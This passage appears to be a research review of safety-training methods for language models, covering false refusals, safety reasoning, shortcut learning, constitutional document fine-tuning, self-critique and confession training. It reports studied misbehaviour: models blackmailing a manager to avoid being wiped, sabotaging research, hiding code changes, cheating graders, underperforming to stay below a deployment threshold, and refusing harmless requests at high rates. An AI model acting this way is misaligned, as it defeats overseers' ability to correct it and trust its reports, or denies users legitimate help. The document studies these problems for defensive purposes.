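### Reducing false refusals with more data

AltTrain's false refusals fell sharply as its dataset grew:

| Examples | R1-Qwen: harmful | False refusals | R1-Llama: harmful | False refusals |
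|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.2% | 71.6% | 4.6% | 22.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| 3,000 | 10.4% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Average reasoning accuracy changed by less than two points. In and colleagues suggest that a model can learn the layout from a small dataset, while a larger one has enough variety for it to learn to judge harm accurately. This is encouraging for the format, because a high rate of false refusals after training on 1,000 examples could then fall with more data.

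The mix of requests had an even larger effect. With 1,000 examples and no harmless requests, both models refused about 84% of XSTest. With 500 harmless requests, they refused 2% or less but gave harmful responses about 73% of the time, not far below the rates before training. Every target followed the same three steps, so the layout alone does not determine which requests a model refuses. Part of the improvement from 500 to 3,000 examples may also come from the larger number of harmless requests.

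Wang, Tu and colleagues tried a similar remedy for STAR-1. They had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the dataset's harmful requests and added 915 of them, with full reasoning and answers. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless XSTest requests not refused rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

A small amount of safety data can be enough if it is included when a model is first trained to reason. Yong and Bach mixed 50 STAR-1 examples into the 1,000 science and maths examples used to create a reasoning model, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests with no loss of reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe responses, the model still made an excuse for the user but refused anyway.

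### Whether the reasoning has to be written out

A model could learn from written safety reasoning without writing any when it answers users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models were much safer with their reasoning switched off. Yong and Bach's findings suggest why, since a model that writes no reasoning can't use it to justify helping with a harmful request.

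PreSafe uses this by making the safety decision first. It cut R1-Qwen's attack success rate from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak, whose requests are better disguised. With the same targets but without the extra loss, the rates were 11.2% and 53.6%. Training on immediate refusals was thus nearly enough for plain requests, but most of the protection against disguised ones came from the extra loss.

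In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that visible safety reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model decides. They approximate the effect of that reasoning with small changes to the model's weights, so that the model reaches a safe decision without writing the reasoning out. Attack success was 43% lower than with strong alternatives. However, developers also lose text that could help them see why the model refused.

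Two other experiments seem to favour written reasoning. Lee, Park and colleagues removed the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals but left it in the harmless examples. They report the average of the three harmful-response rates and the false refusal rate, so lower is better. For R1-Llama, this average rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. The average doesn't show whether the model gave more harmful responses or refused more harmless requests. Qwen3-0.6B was an exception. Its average improved from 29.6% to 27.0%, though its reasoning accuracy still fell.

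Wang, Tu and colleagues removed the reasoning from STAR-1. The table gives the share of safe responses, averaged over four tests.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| R1-Qwen, 7 billion | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Llama, 8 billion | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen chat model, 1.5 billion | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen chat model, 7 billion | 93.8% | 97.5% |
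| Llama chat model, 8 billion | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Reasoning in the training targets helped the reasoning models, especially the smallest, and slightly hurt the chat models. The best targets apparently resemble how the model already responds, and the results with swapped data support the same conclusion.

These experiments don't settle whether a model has to write out its reasoning when it responds, because removing the reasoning from the training targets changes both what the model learns from and what it later writes. A better test would train a model on full safety reasoning and then suppress that reasoning when it responds. Long reasoning does seem unnecessary, since AltTrain's models used an average of only 69 tokens per request.

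### Shortcuts that safety training can teach

A model can write about policy and intent and still react to a single word. When In and colleagues asked a STAR-1 model where to buy something to weed a garden, it refused because of the word "weed". Their own model sometimes refused harmless requests containing "kill" and could miss harmful intent behind a phrase such as "for educational purposes".

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, studied two such shortcuts. The first is sensitive vocabulary, similar to the refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues described. The second is the chat template, the standard text and special tokens that surround the user's request. After Liu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Qwen on safe responses to STAR-1's harmful requests, the model resisted 99.0% of attacks based on StrongREJECT, but only 77.7% when they removed the template and left the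 request unchanged.

During RL, the model learned both shortcuts in turn. It relied increasingly on the template for about 40 steps. This reliance then declined, but false refusals kept rising until about step 100, which suggests that the model had switched to relying on sensitive words. By then its reward was close to the maximum, so little training signal remained to correct the habit.

The remedy changes both the data and the loss. Liu and colleagues hide one word of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes. They give the most influential words to GPT-4o, which writes harmless requests that contain them, and they train on these with helpful answers. To weaken the link with the template, they compute the loss twice:

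L = L(y | X) + α L(y | X′)

y is the target, X is the full input, X′ is the same input with the template hidden from the model, and α is the weight on the second loss. The table gives the results for R1-Qwen. The third column shows how many points safety fell without the template, and the last two are averages over several tests.

| Training | Safe responses | Drop without template | False refusals | Reasoning |
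|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| SFT | 90.2% | 12.8 | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| SFT with DeShortcut-Align | 86.1% | 3.6 | 33.7% | 62.8% |
| RL | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| RL with DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% | 65.8% |

The method helped with both shortcuts, but the model still refused 31% of harmless requests, which is far too many. Choosing influential words accounted for only part of the benefit. In a version without the second loss, false refusals fell from 48.7% to 35.3% with harmless requests built around random words, and to 28.0% with those built around the most influential words. The choice of words mattered more for safety, which fell to 80.2% with random words and 85.9% with influential ones.

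Safety training also isn't the only source of dependence on the template. Qwen3-4B was already 13.8 points less safe without its template before Liu and colleagues trained it, and ordinary safety SFT increased the gap only to 15.8 points. RL with their method reduced it to 5.4.

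## Reasons in the visible answer, and documents instead of chats

A trainer who wants a model to learn the reasons for good conduct can put them in a separate reasoning section, in the answer that the user reads, or in a document that contains no conversation. Anthropic tried the last two, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

### An opportunity for blackmail

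The main tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of what models do when a harmful act would serve their goal. In one scenario, the model has instructions to serve American interests and handles a company's email. It learns from the messages that a manager called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

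The people and companies are fictional. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. The model it examined misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem to a gap in training. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats in which the model didn't use tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes science fiction about dangerous AIs. As some support for this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

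### Good conduct with and without reasons

To fix this, Kutasov and colleagues trained on similar scenarios. They had Claude invent situations in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. The model's average misalignment rate on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, they generated new responses with an added system prompt that described an AI that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans. They removed the prompt before training, as in context distillation. The AI declined the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often discussed its values and why it was declining. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

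Extended thinking, the separate reasoning that Claude can write before an answer, was off in all of this data, so the reasons were part of the visible response. Unlike deliberative alignment, this method doesn't need targets for the model's private reasoning. Training on such targets may make that reasoning less informative to developers.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
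| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The datasets behind the 15% and 3% results had the same kind of scenario, showed the same good conduct and were roughly the same size. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results. But besides changing the number of reasons, the system prompt called for honesty and deference to people, and the model could have learned those attitudes without learning anything from the explanations.

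The plainer responses also contained some reasons. In one, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival system for assessing damaged boats because that would compromise its integrity. A stricter test would delete the reasons from the better responses and change nothing else, as Kim and Kim did with refusals. Another option is to swap reasons between transcripts, as Alderete and colleagues did.

Visible reasons may also work much like a chain of thought when they come before the action. In the Kyle scenario, one model trained on the advice data considered five options, including blackmail, before deciding to comply with the shutdown. But models that chose blackmail often reasoned first too. One called it an "ethical gray area" and went ahead. So the presence of reasoning alone can't explain the improvement.

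Kutasov and colleagues also put a ruthless system prompt, which tells the model to stop at nothing, before good responses during training, and report that this reduced misalignment further. The prompt is roughly the reverse of an inoculation prompt because it makes the good response less likely, which leaves the model more to learn.

### The difficult advice data

A model trained on scenarios so close to the test may get a low score only because it recognises the situation. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

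Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, an engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences against cyberattacks affect more of the network without human approval. The response does not name a threshold, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It suggests ways to speed up approval and to give automation more freedom where its actions are easy to reverse.

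The data comes from a six-step process based on Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude improve the draft, for example by removing details that no real user would give.
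5. Generate a response, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrite the response to fit it better.

With 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4 did as well as it had with 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. On a broader automated assessment, it also had the best overall misalignment score of the models compared. These results are good evidence that the advice taught something more general than how to pass the blackmail test. They also complicate the original diagnosis, because the data consists of chats without tools, yet it improved behaviour in tests that require tools.

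The last step of the process, rewriting the response (step 6), mattered most. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training at all. Skipping the rewrite of the user's message (step 4) gave a rate of 2%, which is within the margin of error.

This is strong evidence against crediting the format alone. The unrevised responses were also advice to users with dilemmas, and Claude wrote them under a prompt based on the constitution, so they presumably gave reasons too. The final step changed how well the responses reflected the constitution. It could also have changed their length, tone or structure, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

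Unrevised responses had worked well when the scenarios resembled the test, where a system prompt alone brought the rate down to about 3%. Perhaps the quality of the reasoning matters more when the model has to apply it to a very different situation. The advice dataset was also only a tenth of the size, so poor examples would do more harm.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar experience with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on single exchanges of difficult advice and tested it in four very different settings. In one, it played a therapist whose client pressed it to confirm a delusion, and in another, it used tools while being pressed to break a rule. The advice data improved results in all four settings, by varying amounts. The researchers also came to consider critique and rewriting the most important stage, though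 they did not test this systematically.

They found that models also copy the surface features of such data. In an early version, the example responses asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" In a later test, they removed examples that opened by validating the user's feelings. The share of responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, while the safety measure, how often the model confirmed delusions, stayed about as low as before.

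Another experiment casts some doubt on how much a rule's justification matters. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from one of them, loyalty to America. The resulting models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty, even after RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

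This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Khursheed and colleagues varied the reasons in the constitution, not how much explanation the responses included. They also trained only one model per constitution. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, a less direct reason than concern for the people who might get hurt.

### The same material as documents and as chat

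Conversations may not be the best way to teach a model what its constitution contains. Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on machine-written documents, much as in pretraining. They then trained the model on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could converse. The table sketches one principle in three genres.

| Genre | Sketch of a target |
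|---|---|
| Document | A podcast transcript in which two hosts discuss why Claude objects openly to an instruction it thinks is wrong, instead of secretly working around it. |
| Chat | A user asks what Claude does when it disagrees with an instruction, and Claude's answer gives the same account. |
| Story | An AI that manages a ship's cargo thinks the captain is making a mistake. It worries about seeming disloyal, tells her anyway, and leaves the decision to her. |

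To compare documents with chat, the researchers had Claude write a question for each document, with a lightly reworded version of the document as the answer. They trained separate models on the documents and the chats. This comparison isolates the effect of format better than any other in the study, because the two versions should have nearly the same content and length.

The researchers tried several kinds of document, including some about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like and others about how Claude tends to behave. With every kind, models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. On open-ended questions about values, which are closer to behaviour, documents were only slightly better.

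Their explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, so it readily absorbs information in that form. Chats mainly teach it how to use what it knows. A chat in which the assistant describes its constitution could teach the model that the description is true, or that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic.

*Believe It or Not (2025)* provides some support from experiments that implanted invented facts in models. In one variation, the researchers instructed the model to pretend that the content was true. This prevented the model from adopting any of the facts when they were presented in chats, but with documents it fully prevented adoption of only the most far-fetched facts. The documents did not have to look authentic, since the original model rated most of them as highly synthetic.

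Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a much larger gap on a test closer to behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, all favourable to animal welfare. They then asked each version 26 questions about situations that affect animals, such as whether to remove newly discovered sea creatures for study. The model scored 77% after training on documents and 40% after training on the pairs.

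However, this comparison is less controlled than Anthropic's. The loss covered 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers, which averaged 74 tokens each. The content also differed, since the documents stated that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals, while the answers only showed an assistant being compassionate. In a separate experiment, documents that linked compassion to AI like this worked noticeably better than documents that didn't. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to format alone.

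### From knowing the constitution to acting on it

Anthropic's documents also changed behaviour. After training on a large set of constitutional documents and positive stories, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is far above the earlier 22% partly because it covers only blackmail, while the 22% averages three tests. The model had also received only light chat training. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens of documents, the largest amount tested.

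The most effective documents either imitated ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts and academic papers, or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report. Kutasov and colleagues think the variety of formats helped.

Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. The researchers used narration to show why a character acted as it did, including its doubts and how it dealt with criticism. Adding about 12,000 stories that portrayed good mental health reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

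The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% shows that the documents helped, but not that presenting the material as documents rather than chats made a difference. The baseline model was trained without the document stage, and the comparison with chat used only questions about the constitution, so nobody yet knows how much the same material would have reduced blackmail in chat form.

A model may also know the constitution without acting on it. Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, but the models had trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, which could account for both differences. Google DeepMind found that Gemini learned from documents to state the desired traits before it reliably showed them in conversation. The team needed many weeks to get any good results from documents, and early attempts often damaged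 the model's other abilities.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Their documents described a charter for choosing crews fairly, without regard to cost. They then fine-tuned the models on assignments that followed only five of the charter's seven rules. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing an AI applying them.

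This may be one reason Anthropic has had success with stories, which show a character acting on its principles. It also suggests that demonstrations still help when the target is a document, so choosing whether to describe good conduct or show it is partly separate from choosing between documents and chats.

### How long the effect lasts

A developer needs the effect of training on documents to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether it does with four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, and then one trained on ordinary data, one on high-quality harmlessness data and one on questions about Claude's values. All four then went through RL. The versions trained on documents kept their advantage, and their alignment continued to improve.

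However, for RL, the researchers chose environments designed to teach harmlessness because these were the most likely to reduce misalignment. The experiment therefore shows that the effect survives RL with a similar aim, but it didn't test RL that rewards success at coding or other tasks where breaking a rule might help. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments encouraged cheating.

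Results from other groups are mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining (2026)*, documents about well-behaved AIs reduced a misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through later training. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers tried to scale this up. They gave a model about the size of o4-mini 340 million tokens of the same kind of document, then trained it to reason about maths, code and similar subjects.

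Afterwards, the model did better than one trained without the documents on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' subject matter. The two models did not differ significantly on average on tests that involved carrying out tasks. Documents about badly behaved AIs produced similar results to documents about good behaviour on those tests and on most of the chat tests. One exception was blackmail, where the model trained on documents about good behaviour did better.

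This is a serious negative result, but it does not directly test Anthropic's method. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs making good choices and did not explain a constitution. OpenAI's later training included no safety data, while Anthropic's included a good deal. Documents may work mainly by influencing what a model learns from safety training, in which case leaving out that training would remove most of the benefit.

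Later examples can also override the documents. Baines and colleagues first fine-tuned their ship-dispatching model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this to 13%, even though the model had been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter. The model could still describe the charter and still endorsed it in conversation.

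The type of later training also mattered. In another model trained without reasoning, documents about the charter raised compliance by 34 points over a control model when supervised examples followed, but by only 8 points when RL followed. The setting was artificial and most results came from single runs, but it shows that a small amount of conflicting data can outweigh a large set of documents.

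Even unrelated data can weaken the effect. After training on 2,500 ordinary chat examples, Brazilek and Tidmarsh's document-trained model scored 48%, and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%, so the documents' advantage had disappeared, partly because the question-and-answer model had improved. The researchers suspect that order matters, since they trained a finished chat model on the documents, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* started from base models. Anthropic also started from a base model, and Google DeepMind found that doing so seemed to help.

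### Limits of the blackmail tests

The original scenarios have become less useful as a measure of progress. *Narration-of-Thought (2026)* repeated two of them with four newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and none took the harmful action. The researchers suspect that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers now train models to refuse them. Anthropic's own experiments partly avoid this problem because the company pretrained the models before publishing the scenarios.

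A newer benchmark, *AM-Bench (2026)*, gives more informative results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and gave full reasons in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' account, since Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test and applied the broader methods to later models. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Sonnet 4.5's remaining 14.6% can include good behaviour with incomplete reasons.

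Models can also fail in ways the blackmail tests don't cover. In a follow-up study using simulated workplaces, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf.

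## Self-critique and self-report as part of the output

An agent that hides a change to some code may be better able than anyone else to point it out. Developers can train a model to examine its own work, and can use the resulting text in three ways: use a critique to write a better target and then discard the critique, keep the critique in the target, or have the model add a report after its answer. The table compares four methods. Critique fine-tuning and answer-then-check both keep the critique in the target.

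| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write | Can the critique change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and revision | A request | A revised answer | Yes, but only before training |
| Critique fine-tuning | A question and an answer that may be wrong | A critique of that answer | No |
| Answer-then-check | A request | A draft, a check and a final answer | Yes, every time the model responds |
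| Confession | A request, its own answer and an instruction to report | A report on the answer | No |

### Critiques that never reach the target

In the first stage of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote the answer to fix the problems. It could repeat the critique and revision with other principles. If asked for help with a burglary, for example, the model might explain how to force a window, point out in its critique that this helps with a crime, and decline in its revision. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the request and the revision, with only the revision as the target.

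The critique shaped the target's content, but the model got no practice at writing critiques and did not write one when it answered users. Anthropic's researchers found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and that their larger models revised answers about as well without writing a critique first. Rewriting the answers can still matter a great deal, as it did for Kutasov and colleagues' difficult advice data.

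### Learning to criticise an answer

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question and an answer that might be wrong, and computed the loss only on a critique of that answer. For example, given the question "What is 15% of 80?" and the answer "15 × 80 = 1,200", the model would be trained to write that the answer multiplies by 15 instead of 0.15 and that the correct result is 12. After training, the model receives only a question and answers it without writing a critique.

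Sin and colleagues used the same loss to train on explanations placed after an answer, but here the answer is often wrong. The data came from 50,000 questions, mostly about maths, with answers that other models had extracted from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct. For comparison, Wang, Yue and Chen trained models by ordinary SFT on the original answers, on answers that GPT-4o had approved, and on GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

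| Base model | Before training | SFT on original answers | Best SFT version | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 16.1% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 20.2% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 35.1% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best SFT version by 3.5 to 10.4 points. Using the original answers as targets made every model worse, but the same answers were useful as material to critique.

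Several controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggest that the critique format caused the gain. The model scored 55.2% when trained on critiques about as long as ordinary answers, so length explains little of the gain. It scored 55.1% when the critiques were of its own answers. The comparison with SFT on GPT-4o's answers (50.4%) matters most, because the questions and the teacher were the same.

The critic's quality still mattered. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, only 1.6 points above SFT on GPT-4o's answers. Even GPT-4o made mistakes in about 20% of the 50 critiques the researchers checked by hand.

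Wang, Yue and Chen found that models trained to criticise did worse when they criticised and refined their own outputs than when they answered directly. The models overlooked errors and flagged correct solutions as wrong.

### Training on a model's own critiques

Later work made self-critiques more useful by filtering them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had reasoning models solve maths problems and criticise their own solutions. They kept a critique only if it agreed with the known correct answer, whether or not the solution was right. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of the models' own correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark for models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

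| Model size | Before training | Own correct solutions | Own filtered critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| 7 billion | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| 14 billion | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

The gains are smaller than those from GPT-4o's critiques, and the smallest model barely improved. But these models could already reason at length and had no stronger teacher.

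GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on whether its reflections were truthful, constructive, specific, thorough and informative. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the 7-billion-parameter model further, to 65.1%. It also raised another 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepScaleR, from 47.2% to 50.7%, whereas critiques alone had left that model at 47.3%.

Wang, Song and colleagues also report that the models' reflections became more effective, but their evidence for this is weak. They measure the share of reflection phrases that appear in correct responses, which tends to rise with accuracy even if the reflections have no effect. The measure does show how much reflection accompanies failure. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model was right 55.6% of the time, but only 26% of its reflections were in correct responses. Its wrong responses therefore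 contained more than three times as many reflections on average as its correct ones, perhaps because hard problems cause both errors and rechecking.

### Checking a draft before answering

In answer-then-check, the model criticises its own draft and can change course before the user sees anything. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, designed it for jailbreaks, which can disguise a request so well that the harm becomes obvious only in the answer. Suppose that a user asks for a scene in which a character explains, step by step, how she gets into her neighbour's flat. The target might be:

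- *Draft summary:* I should have the character describe which tool she uses on the lock and how she avoids being noticed.
- *Check:* This would give working instructions for a burglary, which the policy on non-violent crimes forbids. The fictional setting doesn't change that.
- *Final answer:* I can't include a working method for breaking in.

The draft is one to five sentences long. Tags mark the draft and the check so software can hide them from the user. The check is part of every response, unlike a reset token, which appears only when a response has gone wrong.

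The researchers got harmful drafts from Dolphin, a model trained without refusals. Another model summarised Dolphin's answers, and a third wrote the checks after seeing the relevant policy. Of the 80,426 examples in the final dataset, 56% are harmless requests, most of which imitate the style of jailbreaks.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score for safe responses is an average over plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT and seven attacks based on them. The HarmBench classifier judged the responses, which is fairer than using Llama Guard, since that model had filtered the training data and supplied the safety reward for RL. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on maths, coding and general knowledge.

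| Version | Safe responses | XSTest false refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 6.4% | 61.9% |
| Original, with Llama Guard checking its outputs | 87.1% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| SFT on ordinary responses (WildJailbreak) | 84.9% | 5.2% | 54.5% |
| STAIR, another method that reasons about safety | 94.6% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Answer-then-check, SFT | 95.8% | 2.8% | 59.8% |
| Answer-then-check, RL | 99.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |

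Answer-then-check made the model safer and reduced false refusals, but lowered its reasoning scores by a few points. On OKTest, the SFT version still refused 11.3% of harmless requests. The many harmless examples probably helped, since each came with an explanation of why the draft was acceptable.

Cao and colleagues also trained a version of answer-then-check on only the 63,000 of their examples that came from WildJailbreak. It resisted attacks better than a model given the ordinary WildJailbreak training, which used 262,000 examples. This is evidence that the format helps, although the checks also added policy content that the ordinary responses lacked.

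It is less clear whether the draft itself produces the benefit. The researchers built their own version of deliberative alignment, which reasons about policy without drafting an answer. Averaged across two attacks, 90.0% of its responses were safe, compared with 93.3% for answer-then-check after SFT. Both refused the same share of XSTest requests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reasoning about policy in any form.

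Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned the layout from a small part of the dataset, performing about as well with 500 examples as with all 80,426. The researchers trained on the small set for 15 passes instead of two, and tested the resulting model only on plain requests and three attacks. They left out the version of PAIR that adapts to the model under attack, which was the most successful attack on the model trained on the full dataset. The result therefore doesn't show that 500 examples protect a model as well against an attacker who adapts.

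Checking also makes responses longer, raising Qwen's average on maths problems from 550 to 911 tokens. Training on 1,000 additional ordinary examples without a check taught the model to skip it for normal questions, which cut the average to 600 tokens with little loss of safety.

### When the draft is harmful

The method works by letting the model plan a harmful answer in a draft, so the draft may itself be dangerous. After SFT, drafts for plain harmful requests scored 0.62 for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, while the final answers scored 0.98. A company can hide the drafts from its users, but anyone running an open model can read them.

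Cao and colleagues addressed this with RL that rewarded safe drafts as well as safe final answers. Average draft safety across plain requests and three attacks rose from 0.79 to over 0.99. This solves the leak but changes how the method works. If the model already drafts a safe response, the check has little to correct, so the model must be recognising the harm before or while writing the draft. The final answers also became safer, so this may be a good outcome, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the check.

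### A report with its own reward

Confessions leave the answer alone and ask the model to describe it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a report with three parts:

- every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed
- an analysis of whether it followed each one
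- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During RL, a separate judge scores the report only for honesty and completeness. That score does not affect the answer's reward, so the model is not penalized for reporting that it broke a rule.

In OpenAI's example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of the counts are wrong. In its confession, it reports that it tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

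Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the rewards need to be separate. They imagine a hard coding task on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. They also suppose the judge of the confession believes a false denial half the time. The table of expected rewards below adds the assumption that the judge accepts a true report 90% of the time. In the single-reward column, one judge grades the task after reading the report, so admitting to cheating earns nothing and denying it leaves the grade unchanged.

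| What the model does | Single reward | Separate reward for the answer | Separate reward for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly and reports truthfully | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cheats and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats and admits it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When a single reward covers both the answer and the self-report, a model does best by cheating and denying it. Rewarding the two separately makes admitting the cheating the better choice, because the answer's reward is the same either way. This works even if the judge is easy to fool, as long as it is more likely to accept a true admission than to believe a false denial. Barak and colleagues expect this condition to hold often, because a model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did so, and one specific admission is easier to verify than a whole answer.

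In the table, cheating still earns five times as much reward as an honest attempt, so this training gives the model no reason to stop cheating. If a developer reduced the answer's reward whenever the model confessed, the incentives would move back towards those in the single-reward column.

### What confessions reveal and miss

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of responses. This figure is a share of all responses, so it doesn't show how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions. If it had broken them in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

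OpenAI tested the incentives directly by using a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was again to write sentences of specified lengths. The judge was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to fool it with false word counts. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted almost every failure. This is good evidence that a model can report honestly on its answers even as they get worse, at least when the failure is as easy to describe as a wrong word count.

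In a later run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, since the model already rarely made false confessions. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say it was unsure whether anything had gone wrong. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become more thorough or decisive.

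Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform because scoring above a threshold would stop its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as borderline, but the motive is arguably what a developer would most want to know, since wrong answers alone could just mean that the questions were hard.

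Almost all the other misses that OpenAI examined came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. Rewarding honesty can't fix this directly, because a model that sincerely believes a false answer will report that it answered correctly. Confessions are therefore better suited to finding deliberate shortcuts than factual errors.

The fixed structure of a confession also limits what it reveals. A model may answer the confession's questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which its chain of thought might mention. In early tests of whether a monitor could detect influences such as a hint in the prompt, confessions sometimes helped but were often less useful than the chain of thought. However, they still worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought.

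### Learning to admit from examples

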